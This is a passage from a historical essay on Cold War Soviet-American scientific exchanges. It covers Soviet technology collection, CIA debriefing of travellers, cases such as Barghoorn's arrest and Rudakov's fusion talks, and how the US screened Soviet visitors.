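| Conference on Millimetric and Submillimetric Equipment | Fuzes that use very short radio waves to sense a nearby target | KGB |
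| Symposium on Solar Energy Conversion | Cheaper and more efficient coating of solar components for spacecraft | GRU |

The VPK chose these meetings beforehand, so the collection was planned. What the collectors did there is less clear. They may have listened to talks, questioned speakers over coffee or bought the proceedings. The Pentagon's list of notable acquisitions describes the GRU's gain from the International Radar Conference as "documents", which suggests that much of the information came from printed papers.

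People who attended conferences could learn of findings before journals published them, as the National Academies panel pointed out, and could talk informally with other scientists about work in progress. Most of the formal papers would eventually reach libraries, so when American officials barred Soviet-bloc scientists from a meeting, as they did in the early 1980s, they could delay access to a paper but could not prevent it unless the paper was also withdrawn.

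By Soviet estimates, information from the listed conferences, mostly the first three, saved millions of rubles in long-range military research, or about 100 man-years of work. Material the same collectors got elsewhere saved far more. Documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter alone saved more than 1,000 man-years and shortened the development of a Soviet counterpart by about five years. Two ministries, one for aviation and one for armour and electro-optics, together saved more than 100,000 man-years between 1976 and 1980.

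These figures are good only for rough comparison. The F-18 estimate comes to as much as $55,000 per man-year and the estimate for the two ministries to less than $8,000, so whoever made the conversions did not use a consistent rate. A second National Academies panel warned in 1987 that the Soviet officials who wrote the Farewell papers had an interest in exaggerating their successes to their superiors. The Pentagon acknowledged this habit but thought the savings estimates were conservative. Exaggeration would presumably have affected the conference figures as well, so the gap between conferences and stolen radar documents is probably real. The accounting may still have undervalued conferences, because it mainly counted work that a project could skip or finish sooner, and it would be hard to measure the value of a remark that kept a laboratory from pursuing an approach that would fail.

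### What a visit added to reading

Wylie's own main example gives some support to the argument that Soviet scientists could learn nearly everything from journals. When Popov boasted that his country could buy whatever technical information it needed, he meant publications on open sale. The physicist who dined with him also reported that Popov read the latest work on lasers continuously during his stay, which he could have done in Moscow, though a little later.

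Wylie had replied that a visit made them better at using the journals, but didn't explain how. Twenty years later, Alexander suggested that researchers benefit from knowing who is working on what, which lines look promising and which have failed. This matters most to a country that is behind or can't afford risky projects, because it can avoid repeating the leader's mistakes. Journals are a poor guide to failures because few people write them up. A physicist who had toured the main American laser laboratories might go home knowing which groups' papers to read first and which published results the groups' own colleagues doubted.

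So Wylie's point was valid but limited. Alexander also thought that news of who was working on what was at least as hard to contain as the results, because it spread by even more routes. Preprints, conference programmes and Western colleagues passing through Moscow could all carry some of it.

In 1958, Coriden, who worked on the staff of the intelligence committee that reviewed exchanges, had described a different benefit in *The Intelligence Hand in East-West Exchange Visits*. He wrote that visits had introduced Soviet specialists to some Western methods they should already have known from their thorough coverage of the literature. Apparently they needed personal experience of these methods before they would accept and absorb them. He gave no examples, so it is hard to judge how often this happened. It is plausible, though, because an engineer in a cautious system could make a better case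 to a ministry for an unfamiliar process if he had seen it running in the United States.

Published work could sometimes help persuade officials to fund research, too. Alexander repeats an American physicist's story about Leonid Rudakov of the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, who was trying to produce nuclear fusion with particle beams. The authorities had hesitated to pay for his work. Then the first major American article on beam weapons mentioned him by name. Senior Soviet officials noticed, and Rudakov said that this assured him full funding: "I no longer have to make neutrons to survive." Soviet scientists often cited Western work to justify their own, and a magazine article could be as useful for this as a trip.

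### Know-how and long stays

Soviet negotiators seem to have found short contacts inadequate. According to Coriden, they began with tours on loosely agreed itineraries, then asked to attend conferences with tours afterwards, and then proposed stays of three to six months. They dropped the proposal for long stays, at least for a time, when the Americans proposed fields of their own. Coriden took the continuing interest in long exchanges as a sign that Moscow had not yet obtained the technical knowledge it wanted, though he warned that the manoeuvres were less clear, and perhaps less deliberate, than his account made them sound.

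The National Academies' Corson panel argued that length mattered because know-how usually takes long, hands-on experience to acquire. Papers and brief conversations rarely convey it. The panel was most concerned about research that produces a "recipe", the series of practical steps that turns a scientific principle into something a factory can make. In such cases, the principle may be in every textbook but still have little practical use without the recipe.

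More of this work was moving onto campuses. The equipment for making a device was often only an extension of the equipment for studying it, and universities were taking more money from industry. The National Academies panel gave microelectronics as an example. Soviet scientists on the IREX programme stayed for nine months or a year, long enough to learn as apprentices do. In its report, the panel therefore singled out long participation in research, rather than lectures or publications, as a special concern.

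Soviet attempts at copying partly support the panel's reasoning. Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to reproduce the American B-29 bomber, and later officials gave similar orders for integrated circuits. According to Alexander, such projects usually took years, and the people involved complained that copying set Soviet work back by nearly as long. He added that the complaint might be self-serving.

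But Pentagon evidence from the 1980s shows that copying could succeed without an apprenticeship. Soviet engineers made a modified version of Intel's 8080A microprocessor and kept the equivalent American part number. The Pentagon concluded that equipment was generally of more immediate value to Soviet industry than know-how. It also expected copying to become harder as chips grew more complex, because engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and master the processing steps. Knowledge of those steps would then matter more, so the Corson panel's concern looks better founded as a forecast than as an account of what had already happened.

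### A lecture, a tour and a year in a laboratory

In 1976, a Pentagon advisory task force chaired by Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments tried to rank the ways technology passes from one country to another. Its findings appeared that year in the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology*. Groups from four industries (airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices) rated 17 mechanisms and largely agreed. All four rated technical exchange with ongoing contact as highly effective, close behind turnkey factories and joint ventures. They rated commercial visits low or low to medium, and sales literature and trade exhibits lowest.

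The task force thought a transfer's effectiveness depended on how actively the donor took part. In an effective transfer, the recipient asks for information, tries it and keeps coming back, often for several years, with new questions that a brochure cannot answer. The recipient also needs a clear goal, competent people and an industry that can supply parts and instruments. The task force believed the Soviet Union had all of these.

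The Defense Science Board group called its ranking arbitrary and was thinking of companies, not universities. It did not rank scientific exchanges between governments, but it warned that they could actively transfer technology. Still, a year in a university laboratory has much in common with the training and continuing contact near the top of the list. A professor may even teach more freely than a firm, which has trade secrets to protect.

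Alexander and the Corson panel separated scientific information into theory, knowledge of who is doing what, know-how, and what is built into equipment. The rough comparison below sets the three kinds of visit against reading, and leaves out equipment because it has to be shipped.

| Contact | Theory and results | Who is doing what, and what has failed | Know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading journals | Most of what is published, after a delay | Some, but little about failures | Very little |
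| Hearing a lecture | One group's results, often before publication | Some, mainly from conversation afterwards | Very little |
| A short tour | Little beyond what the hosts have published | A fair amount about the sites visited | An occasional missing detail, and proof that a method works |
| A year in a laboratory | The group's results as they emerge | Nearly everything about that group | A great deal, if the visitor does the work and the hosts teach |

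A year in a laboratory passes on far more know-how than a tour, and a tour passes on slightly more than a lecture. A well-prepared specialist, though, might learn more from an hour with the right speaker than from a week of guided visits. A long stay passes on only the know-how of one laboratory, and the visitor has to be able to use it at home. Soviet institutes were short of good instruments and often had to build their own, so a technique learned on American equipment might have been of little use for years.

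By this measure, Wylie may have been wrong to base his case on Popov rather than Roman. Much of what Popov wanted was in print. Roman's field, powder metallurgy, depends heavily on practical technique, and he could teach whatever he learned to the people in his Minsk laboratory.

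## How American agencies collected from the same exchanges

American intelligence officers collected from the exchanges mainly by influencing where Americans went and asking them afterward what they had seen. They also asked Americans about the Soviet visitors they had met in the United States. The officers could not order a scientist to go to Moscow or make him talk when he came back.

### From Iowa to a standing committee

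In 1955 a Soviet farm delegation toured Iowa's cornfields. The White House soon asked the CIA for all the intelligence it had obtained from the visit. The reports came from the agency's Contact Division, which questioned Americans who had dealt with foreigners. The CIA's informal history, written in about 1974, describes this as probably the first time American intelligence became involved in the exchanges.

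Several American scientists who were already Contact Division sources had private invitations to visit the Soviet Union. Ashcraft, the division's chief, saw an unusual chance to learn about the country that mattered most to his agency. But the scientists feared that a trip to Moscow would count against them when they came home. Ashcraft therefore wrote a memorandum asking the government to approve such visits in a policy statement, to protect the travellers from stigma.

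The approval came with NSC 5607, the policy Eisenhower adopted in June 1956. The CIA's historian lists three safeguards behind it: the intelligence agencies would advise the State Department on proposed exchanges, the FBI would handle counterintelligence, and officers would collect foreign intelligence from Americans who took part. Officials seem to have seen this collection as compensation for what Soviet visitors would learn.

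By then the agencies had already set up the committee that later became COMEX, with William Bundy of the CIA as chairman and Guy Coriden as executive secretary. They placed its staff inside Contact Division because they saw exchanges as a way to collect information rather than as a subject for analysts. Coriden was therefore partly judging his own work when he wrote favourably about the American system in his 1958 article on the exchanges.

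### Proposing topics and bargaining for sites

At first the committee mostly commented on exchanges that others had proposed. Its members soon found that this favoured Moscow, because the US government had too few approved topics of its own to propose. They began suggesting topics to the State Department, which added some of them to the projects in the Lacy–Zarubin Agreement. Coriden thought the resulting schedule promised the United States "at least an even break".

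Because the exchanges were reciprocal, the committee could help get Americans into particular places by advising the State Department on which Soviet sites to request in return. Coriden wrote that they hoped to reach installations and whole areas that no one had visited. By 1958 they had reached some, though he did not name them.

A refusal to allow a visit could also be useful, since it suggested which places Soviet officials considered sensitive. It was weaker evidence than a visit, because officials might also refuse out of embarrassment at a backward factory or because two ministries could not agree.

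The State Department had trouble controlling the American side of the exchanges. Some Americans who read in the newspapers that their government favoured exchanges made elaborate plans to entertain Soviet visitors. They asked for nothing in return and did not know that officials might be negotiating a visit in the same field. Coriden wrote that one host wanted Soviet guests to make a conference more attractive, another hoped to make money, and another wanted to show off his plant. The department could only advise them. The problem eased as more hosts wanted trips of their own, and the Soviet habit of not returning invitations helped persuade them that reciprocity was reasonable.

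The government also had no funds to guarantee that an exchange would take place once negotiators had agreed on it. If Soviet officials opened a site that the committee had been asking for, someone outside the government might still have to pay for the Americans to go.

### What Popov gave away

Contact Division debriefed travellers after their trips, but an American who had spent an evening with a Soviet scientist in Boston could also be a good source. The two Americans who described the laser physicist Yuri Popov in 1962 were probably answering debriefing questions. Wylie used their comments to show what Popov was taking back to the Soviet Union, but the comments also contain a fair amount about Soviet laser research.

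The professor of electrical engineering learned that Popov's institute had at least one ruby laser, which apparently could not match the American device that burned through six razor blades. The physicist who dined with Popov learned that he thought American ruby crystals were better than Soviet ones. Although Popov boasted, the things he sought showed where Soviet work was behind. From his questions about the infrared detector, the physicist guessed that Soviet laboratories had neither the device nor any literature on it.

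### Scientists who would not help

American travellers were volunteers, and many felt that their first duty was to science. Wylie complained that most were experts in fields where the Soviet Union lagged, which limited what they could bring back even if they wanted to help. Most also knew no Russian, so they would have had less to report than someone who could read laboratory notices and follow conversations between Soviet scientists.

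Some scientists refused to help. On 24 January 1962 a CIA representative visited Patrick Wall, a biologist at MIT, and asked what direction certain foreign scientists were taking in neurophysiology. Wall explained why he would not answer, and the man left. In *Scientists and the CIA*, a letter to *Science* that April, Wall (1962) admitted that his position was difficult, because his knowledge was freely available and he would have answered the same questions from a colleague "without hesitation".

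But he thought that scientists should ask what their information was for, since they were partly responsible for how others used it. He also worried that a relationship with the CIA would limit discussion between American scientists and their foreign colleagues because, he wrote, people do not speak as freely to an official as to a friend.

Wylie quoted part of this letter as proof that American intelligence was at a disadvantage, but left out Wall's reasons. Those reasons are relevant to Wylie's argument that Americans should assume every Soviet visitor was an agent. Soviet hosts could apply the same reasoning to any American who might talk to Contact Division when he got home, even if no one had briefed him before he left.

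It is not clear how common such refusals were. Twenty years later, Deutch and colleagues found that some researchers were still uncooperative. Scientists who travelled abroad were as lax about reporting as the hosts of Soviet visitors.

### How Soviet officials limited what visitors saw

Soviet officials closed parts of the country and many laboratories to foreigners. At the sites they opened, they could use up a delegation's time. Coriden thought Soviet negotiators liked loose itineraries because their own delegations could plan their visits after arriving in the United States, while Americans in the Soviet Union would get a heavy social schedule and a well-guided tour. When the Soviets asked for tours after American conferences, they offered Americans trips "down the same worn paths" in return.

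Soviet officials also used delay, and negotiations over an itinerary could last six months. By 1958, Coriden had noticed a newer tactic. Soviet officials would hold long, friendly talks and then accept part of an American proposal at the last minute, so the American side had to take less than it had asked for or throw away elaborate plans.

The Soviet government also took precautions with its own citizens. Newspapers or officials repeatedly warned them about talking freely to Western visitors, and Soviet delegations to the United States insisted on bringing their own interpreters. Coriden had strong evidence that people who answered or sent invitations without permission had suffered for it. Wylie, drawing on a 1955 book about Soviet military law, added that a serviceman could get ten to twenty years in a labour camp for disclosing protected military information, even through carelessness.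 This information included the country's economic reserves and the number of people it could mobilise. A Soviet engineer had good reason to be careful even when asked a harmless question about how many people worked at his plant.

The precautions did not always work. One Soviet scientist told a friendly American interpreter that officials had summoned him to Moscow without saying why. He arrived without even a toothbrush and learned that he was leaving the next morning for three weeks in the United States.

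### Coriden's comparison

Coriden compared the arrangements in four countries, but the CIA redacted two of them before releasing his article in 1996. The released text compares the United States, which he knew at first hand, with the Soviet Union, whose system he said Americans could only guess at. The table summarises this comparison and adds Wylie's point about volunteers.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
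|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intelligence, policy and propaganda, mixed with the private aims of hosts and travellers | Technical and propaganda gain |
| Money | No government funds to guarantee an agreed visit | Unlimited resources |
| Invitations | Private citizens could arrange their own | One official invitation for each subject |
| Travellers | Volunteers | Specialists chosen for their usefulness, whether or not they wanted to go |
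| Main weakness | Private aims that conflicted with the intelligence plan | Security officials who could frustrate efforts to gain technical knowledge |

Coriden thought the six-month delays in the last row came from a conflict inside the Soviet government. Officials who wanted Western technology had to offer access to Soviet sites in return, while the security services wanted to keep foreigners out. He concluded that the security services were prevailing and that the Soviet Union was losing access to technical knowledge as a result. Four years later, Wylie described the Soviet side as far more unified.

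Coriden sometimes envied his counterparts in the other countries, but he judged the American advantages to be "just a little greater than theirs", partly because American agencies cooperated well enough to plan which Soviet sites they wanted to penetrate. But he inferred the Soviet arrangements from the behaviour of negotiators, and he did not know where the Soviet effort was really centred. The internal Soviet conflict he described is plausible, but it may have been less decisive than it looked from Washington.

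### Barghoorn's arrest

Frederick Barghoorn, the chairman of Russian studies at Yale, had helped to arrange the exchanges since they began. In the autumn of 1963 he visited the Soviet Union as a tourist. He later told a press conference that on the night of 31 October, outside the Metropole Hotel in Moscow, someone thrust what looked like a roll of newspapers into his hands and Soviet officers seized him (NZPA-Reuter, *Barghoorn Tells Of Arrest*). Americans in Moscow were slow to notice he was missing because they expected him to have left for Warsaw.

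The Soviet news agency Tass announced that state security had arrested Barghoorn for espionage, according to *Espionage Charge*, a newspaper report from that November. The American embassy protested and denied the charge. On 14 November President Kennedy told reporters that Barghoorn "was not on an intelligence mission of any kind", as quoted in CAFE's *It Could Have Happened to Anybody*. The Soviet government released and expelled him soon afterwards. He had spent 16 days in prison, according to Time's *Russia*, and Moscow cited Kennedy's personal concern as its reason for letting him go.

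No one has established why Soviet officials chose to arrest Barghoorn. The United States had just expelled two Soviet diplomats for spying and arrested a Soviet chauffeur in New York, and the former CIA director Allen Dulles suggested that Moscow wanted someone to trade. Time also reported a theory that the arrest was a warning to Soviet citizens who had become too friendly with foreigners. Barghoorn had argued in a book a decade earlier that the Kremlin used fear of foreign spies in this way. After his release, he thought it possible that minor officials had made a mistake.

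Kennedy would presumably have denied the charge in any case. But if Barghoorn's account is right, the evidence against him was a bundle he had not asked for. Moscow never tried him. In *Barghoorn Will Be Back*, the newspaper columnists Allen and Scott later wrote that Barghoorn had privately admitted signing several statements under threat of a long sentence. They gave no public source for the admission, and they put his detention at 18 days, which does not match the other reports.

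American universities reacted quickly. The Harvard Crimson's *Russians Will Visit Here Despite Barghoorn* (1963) reported that Maryland and Georgetown had cancelled plans to receive Soviet visitors. The Inter-University Committee, which then represented 37 universities, asked the State Department to indefinitely postpone talks on the next exchange agreement. The two governments signed one anyway in February 1964, after seven weeks of negotiation, but it cut the academic programmes substantially. Byrnes's *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* attributes the decline that began with this agreement to wider political tensions, so it is hard to say how much the arrest contributed.

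The case shows that a traveller could go to prison even with no sign that he had been collecting intelligence. Debriefing probably made this risk worse, because it gave Soviet officials a factual basis for believing that American scholars talked to the CIA.

### What Washington thought it had gained

The intelligence agencies' exchanges committee wrote an annual assessment of what each side had learned, and in the early 1960s McGrath summarised the latest one. The committee thought the Soviet Union could have made a slight net gain from scientific exchanges, except in atomic energy, where it judged that carefully negotiated visits had left the United States ahead. McGrath did not explain how the committee weighed one visit against another, and its members were partly assessing a programme they had helped to shape.

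The assessment also left out tourism and the cultural programmes. In the agreement's first four years, more than 35,000 American tourists went to the Soviet Union, while 1,200 Soviet tourists came to the United States. McGrath counted this new access to Soviet territory as an intelligence advantage in itself. Most tourists probably had nothing technical to report, but even ordinary facts about a country that had been almost closed under Stalin were useful.

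Atomic energy exchanges may have gone better because the two sides bargained over specific installations and the Atomic Energy Commission had specialists who could understand what they saw. In May 1963 its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, signed a new agreement in Moscow and then toured 14 Soviet sites, ten of them large scientific installations, with nine of the commission's officials and scientists. The Soviet government let the atomic energy agreement lapse in 1966 and renewed it in 1968.

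Soviet scientists openly shared some of the most valuable things Americans learned. At a fusion conference in Novosibirsk in 1968, Soviet physicists announced new results from the tokamak, a ring-shaped device that uses magnets to confine very hot gas. An American who was there recalled in Physics Today's *Special Issue* (1990) that the results led to a major reorientation of magnetic fusion research. He also recalled that when one of the Americans asked after Andrei Sakharov, who had helped invent the tokamak but was not there, their host told them not to ask or they might get a visit from the KGB.

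The Atomic Energy Commission sometimes asked a particular scientist to go. That same year it asked Keith Brueckner, a physicist who had worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, to attend a fusion conference organised by the Soviet Union. According to Scienceline, he came back excited, and he became one of the pioneers of laser fusion. A trip like this is hard to classify as intelligence gathering because, although the commission wanted to know what Soviet scientists were doing, the main result was more American research.

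The best evidence of collection on military subjects is one sentence in an unclassified 1982 memorandum. Deutch and colleagues wrote that Americans on scientific exchanges had produced "significant intelligence reporting of Soviet military technology", but they gave no example. They also thought the flow of information was considerably more balanced when both sides sent senior scientists than when the visitors were less skilled.

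The same group had found no significant damage from the known abuses by Soviet visitors, but this does not show that the United States gained more from the exchanges. American officials knew what their own travellers had reported but had to infer what Soviet travellers had, so they could recognise an American success far more easily than a Soviet one.

### Rudakov's American tour

In July 1976 Leonid Rudakov, the fusion physicist from the Kurchatov Institute, toured American fusion laboratories. His group and Sandia Laboratories in New Mexico were both trying to trigger fusion in a small pellet of fuel by firing an intense beam of electrons at it. Science News' *Electron Beam Fusion* (1976) had reported a claimed Soviet advance in this work that April.

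In talks open to anyone during the tour, Rudakov described a pellet that turned the beam's energy into x-rays, which then compressed the fuel. The trade magazine *Laser Focus* reported in September that the design was unlike anything in the open literature. American weapons laboratories already knew the principle, but the government kept it secret because hydrogen bombs relied on it too.

Rudakov's candour put his American listeners in an awkward position. In the magazine piece *Article on Soviet Beam Weapons*, Robinson (1977) quoted an American physicist who was present at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, where the audience "had to sit with their mouths open" and could not respond. Robinson also suggested that a taunt from a Western scientist contributed to Rudakov's openness.

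On 8 October 1976 *Science* reported that after Rudakov left, officials at each laboratory received telephone calls from Washington asking them not to publicise his talk or give any opinion on what he had said or how much it mattered. It also mentioned a joke that the work was classified at Sandia but declassified in Russia. Robinson independently wrote that the Energy Research and Development Administration, which ran the weapons laboratories, had immediately tried to cover up the ideas, and that the government had since classified much of the material top secret.

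The calls could stop Americans from discussing the idea, but not Rudakov and his colleagues. The magazine reports also drew attention to what officials had hoped to keep quiet. In 1977 a Japanese laser institute cited Rudakov's paper in its annual report. That autumn, two German fusion scientists discussed the approach with Ray Kidder, a weapon designer from Livermore, and one of the Germans said he knew it was classified. Livermore's classification officer wrote to Washington that it might be a mistake to wait until others had experimented with a concept before admitting to knowing about it.

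In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. Kidder argued about the case by letter with the physicist Hans Bethe, who supported the government, and Morland (2002) later published their letters in *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence*. Kidder believed that the principle had not been a secret in any reasonable sense since Rudakov's tour. Bethe replied that a foreign reader would have to be very astute to combine the description of the method in *Laser Focus* with the separate mention of bombs in *Science*. He also thought that the most creative scientists seldom read such magazines.

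Bethe was probably right that few people would have worked out a weapon from two news stories. But this is a weaker defence of the telephone calls than it sounds, because the specialists most likely to understand Rudakov were already working on fusion, and some had heard him speak or could read his paper.

American intelligence learned from the tour how a leading Soviet group was approaching the problem and that at least one of its members would discuss it openly. It is unknown whether Soviet officials had approved what he said. If they had, they did not consider the idea worth protecting, at least in this form; otherwise, their control over a prominent scientist abroad was looser than Wylie had assumed.

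Some Americans read too much into what they learned from the exchanges. Major General George Keegan, recently retired as head of Air Force intelligence, believed that the Soviet Union was developing a beam weapon that could destroy incoming missiles. According to Robinson, Keegan's staff had built their case from satellite pictures, published Soviet papers and visits between Soviet and Western physicists. Rudakov's disclosures helped persuade other analysts. The CIA's scientific advisers accepted that the Soviets had a large research effort, but not Keegan's conclusions about the main test site. Some officials told Robinson that a prototype could be ready by 1978 and a working weapon by 1980, but no such weapon appeared.

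The Soviet lead in fusion was also smaller than Robinson's sources made it sound. By August 1977, Sandia's experimenters believed they had produced about a million fusion neutrons per pulse, similar to what Rudakov's group had reported the year before, according to Physics Today's *Sandia and Kurchatov groups claim electron-beam fusion* (1977). Lasers were already producing about a thousand times as many neutrons.

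The US government kept much of Livermore's related fusion work classified for another 16 years. When the Department of Energy released parts of it in December 1993, it acknowledged that foreign researchers were publishing their own results, as Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994) reported. Many of these results repeated earlier work that Americans had never been allowed to publish.

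## How proposed visits were screened

A Soviet scientist who wanted to work in an American laboratory needed the State Department's approval as well as a willing host. From 1956 a committee of the intelligence agencies advised the department on what the United States might gain and lose from a visit, and from 1963 the armed services gave a separate opinion. The department could then accept the visitor, refuse him, ask for a different university or cut places from his itinerary. It did nearly all of this before he arrived, and afterwards it depended heavily on his hosts.

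### From nomination to itinerary

When the Soviet Ministry of Higher Education nominated a scientist in the mid-1960s for a year of research in the United States, the Inter-University Committee looked for a university that could take him. The State Department's exchanges staff asked other agencies to comment. Until 1966, the staff also met every two weeks with officials from the Defense and Commerce departments, the Atomic Energy Commission, the CIA and the National Academy of Sciences, according to the CIA's informal history.

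The intelligence committee then prepared its opinion. As McGrath described, the CIA's scientific and economic offices assessed the proposal, often along with the Commerce Department and other agencies, and the committee combined their views into a single estimate. The committee weighed what American intelligence might learn against the intelligence and technology the Soviets might gain. Commerce had asked to join the committee in 1959 because it controlled exports of technical data, and telling a foreign visitor how to make something could count as an export.

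The military opinion dealt more narrowly with whether the visit would bring the metallurgist into contact with work under a Defense Department contract. The two opinions could easily differ. His topic might be harmless, but the laboratory hosting him might share a building with a Navy project. Or he might ask to join a civilian group that had no Pentagon money but made the best alloys in the country.

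The FBI advised the State Department separately, because the agencies kept counterintelligence apart from the collection of foreign intelligence. The papers filed with Juengling's *Note for* (1976), an inquiry from the intelligence community's staff about technology transfer, describe the checks in about 1974. The FBI checked each applicant's past for intelligence links. American law also presumed Communist Party members ineligible for visas, a rule that covered most Soviet applicants, so the State Department had to ask the immigration service for a waiver.

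The State Department made the final decision and could overrule the intelligence agencies for diplomatic reasons, though McGrath wrote that it largely followed their technical advice. The universities sometimes objected to a refusal. Byrnes recalls in *Soviet-American Academic Exchanges, 1958-1975* that the universities accepted a refusal when specialists on the Inter-University Committee understood the security grounds for it. When the Defense Department's explanation was unconvincing, the universities sometimes got the scholar admitted.

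Even if the metallurgist got his visa, the State Department might ask the Inter-University Committee to keep him out of a department that did important classified research. The committee sometimes agreed and chose an equally good department elsewhere. Under the 1958 rules, Soviet participants could travel freely within 25 miles of their university. For longer trips, they had to write to the State Department four working days ahead with their route, transport and overnight stops. In July 1962 the State Department opened previously closed areas to exchange visitors, and some bought second-hand cars and toured the country. But it still had to approve their professional travel, and it kept them out of installations and conferences that the Defense Department considered sensitive. These refusals mattered more than the map of closed areas, because most of the sensitive defence plants and laboratories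 were in places that any Soviet visitor could enter.

The intelligence committee changed its name several times, though its work changed less often. It began in 1956 under the Intelligence Advisory Committee and moved in 1959 to the new United States Intelligence Board, keeping the same chairman and secretary. In 1963 President Kennedy thought the board had too many committees, so officials abolished this one and gave its members and duties to an Interagency Intelligence Advisory Group on Exchanges. The United States Intelligence Board's *Interim Report of the Ad Hoc Intelligence Group on Exchanges (IGE)* (1974) proposed a permanent Committee on Exchanges, which was operating as COMEX by 1976. In the Director of Central Intelligence's *Summary Report on Technology Transfer to Communist Countries* (1981), CIA director William Casey told the Senate that he was putting COMEX inside a larger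 committee on technology transfer.

### Estimating gain and loss

In February 1958 the committee applied its formula to the twelve exchanges the United States had already completed. It concluded in its report, now in the CIA's files, that the United States had gained a moderate net advantage. American companies had been guarded with a Soviet automation delegation, while the Americans who made the return visit saw about eleven Soviet installations that no American specialist had visited since the war. The Soviet farm delegation of 1955 saw everything it asked to see, but Soviet officials then withheld information they had promised the Americans. Three exchanges with Poland went smoothly but probably favoured the other side, because American intelligence had little need to know about Polish housing, steel and coal.

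The committee predicted that a 1957 exchange on peat and taconite, a low-grade iron ore, would be a net loss, but the exchange went ahead anyway. The committee later thought its forecast had been right, because the Soviet visitors already knew the American literature and still seemed to find the taconite plants valuable. But it judged the loss to be slight, since the visitors had also given away information about Soviet iron reserves. This is weak support for the method, because the committee was evaluating its own forecast and relied mainly on the visitors' attitude.

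The committee admitted that Soviet gains were much harder to list than American ones. It knew of no case in which visitors had seen classified work, and it had found that visits changed Soviet practice only in farming. Otherwise it relied on small signs, such as one delegate pocketing a tube part and others closely studying a new machine that American publications had already described. An American physicist thought that one Soviet professor had taken home as much as "any ten US scientists" could have absorbed.

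The estimate of what the United States would lose was therefore largely guesswork, and it improved little over time. In 1976 the intelligence agencies still disagreed about how important Western technology was to Moscow, according to the papers filed with Juengling's inquiry.

### The computing requests of 1962

McGrath's main evidence that the system worked was a series of Soviet approaches in 1962, all of them about computers.

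| Soviet request | State Department's answer |
|---|---|
| A. A. Dorodnitsyn, head of the Soviet Academy's computing centre, pressed New York University to take two scientists for two months | Held up the visit to review reciprocity, and had still not approved it when McGrath wrote |
| A student asked to attend the Western Joint Computer Conference in Los Angeles | Refused |
| A letter asked a professor at the University of Illinois whether he would take A. V. Petrosian, a "Yerevan scientific worker", for extended study | Took no action until it had reviewed reciprocity |
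| An education delegation asked to add an IBM site at Rochester to its tour, and a Soviet embassy official took the request directly to the company | Refused, and told the embassy to send such requests to the department |
| M. M. Golansky, an economist visiting through the American Council of Learned Societies, proposed a long tour of places that might show him computers used in economic planning | Cut the tour to a few university computing centres in the east that did only unclassified work |

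None of these requests would have been especially alarming by itself. New York University, Illinois and IBM each had reason to know about only one request, and only officials who saw all five could notice that they concerned the same field. The State Department answered the requests separately, but officials internally treated them as one effort to learn about American research in automation and computing.

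They suspected this partly because Soviet negotiators had just refused to include an exchange of automation specialists in the agreement for 1962–63. The Soviets seemed to want the visits without offering Americans the same access. Byrnes describes a similar case from that year, in which the department refused a computing scholar after the Soviets would not carry out an agreed exchange of computing delegations.

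McGrath gave no direct evidence that anyone in Moscow had planned the five requests together. The VPK's later orders for IBM documents make coordination plausible, but because Soviet computing was behind, several institutes could have had the same idea independently in the same year. The department could ask for reciprocity at New York University and Illinois whichever explanation was right.

Golansky was the most obvious security risk, because he had a record of involvement with Soviet intelligence and was very competent in his field. Yet his request was the only one of the five that the department granted even in part. Officials evidently thought they could limit what he learned by choosing which places he saw. In other cases, Byrnes writes, the department refused some nominees because they had worked as intelligence agents or political officers.

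Ten years later, Soviet computer specialists got much of the access they had sought. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that in October 1972 a Soviet group visited New York University's Courant Institute, an American Telephone and Telegraph research centre and a service centre run by the computer maker Control Data. The group and its American counterparts proposed five topics for joint work. Two of these, systems analysis for economic management and forecasting models for branches of the economy, were close to what Golansky had wanted to study.

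American officials still tried to limit what they gave away. The National Science Foundation told the auditors that it was keeping "tight control" over the pace of computing exchanges, and the plan was to exchange theory rather than hardware or software. The refusals of 1962 had therefore probably delayed Soviet access rather than prevented it, but a delay of several years was still useful in a field that changed so fast.

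### How often reviewers objected

In 1982 Deutch and colleagues published the only overall figures for COMEX's work. The committee formally reviewed about 7 percent of the programmes it screened. About a third of the reviewed programmes posed significant problems of technology transfer, and perhaps half raised "some" concerns. If those two groups did not overlap, about a sixth raised no concern. The other 93 percent of screened programmes were not formally reviewed because COMEX judged them unlikely to cause a significant problem.

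Even after a serious objection, officials usually suggested changing the programme or itinerary, and the visit went ahead.

Carlucci, the deputy defense secretary, gave much higher figures in his letter to *Science* that January. He wrote that at least half of the Soviet nominees each year in the IREX programme for graduate students and young faculty drew a recommendation to refuse their topic or change it significantly. He also wrote that of the 25 scientists whom the Soviet side nominated for the interacademy exchange in 1980, 11 proposed topics with a significant potential for the loss of critical technology.

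Carlucci was arguing for tighter controls, but his figures and the subpanel's can both be right. COMEX screened many kinds of visit, and most probably had little technical content. If it formally reviewed nearly all the Academy's nominees, the share with a significant problem (11 of 25, or 44 percent) is not far above the average of one-third. The overall rate of 7 percent is therefore a poor guide to how a Soviet metallurgist would have fared, because he was much more likely than most visitors to attract a formal review.

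Carlucci also reported a change in what Soviet visitors wanted to study. Until a few years earlier, most of those on IREX's programme for senior scholars had done very basic research, and no one had objected. By 1981 nearly all of them proposed subjects with military applications, such as infrared detectors, composite materials and thin metal films for semiconductors. This fits other evidence that Soviet collectors were paying more attention to universities. But the Pentagon's idea of a military application may also have widened. Carlucci's list included how to machine difficult materials, which could be useful for making tractors as well as aircraft.

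### Visitors whom no one was watching

The screening was more thorough than any monitoring after a visitor arrived. In 1958 no agency wanted to keep track of visitors. Lacy's account of the problem is attached to Carey's *East-West Exchange Program* (1958), a memo to the CIA's director. A government committee on internal security had recommended sending sponsors, interpreters and monitors with visiting groups to report on what the visitors did. But the attorney general said the Justice Department could not keep exchange visitors under surveillance, and the CIA said it could not take on internal security.

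Lacy's staff arranged escorts for official delegations and for people attending the government's own conferences, but could not do so for business visitors or for scientists who came on private invitations. For tourists, officials hoped that American Express tour directors would report anything suspicious to the Justice Department. Lacy thought that even an official escort was at best an "alarm system".

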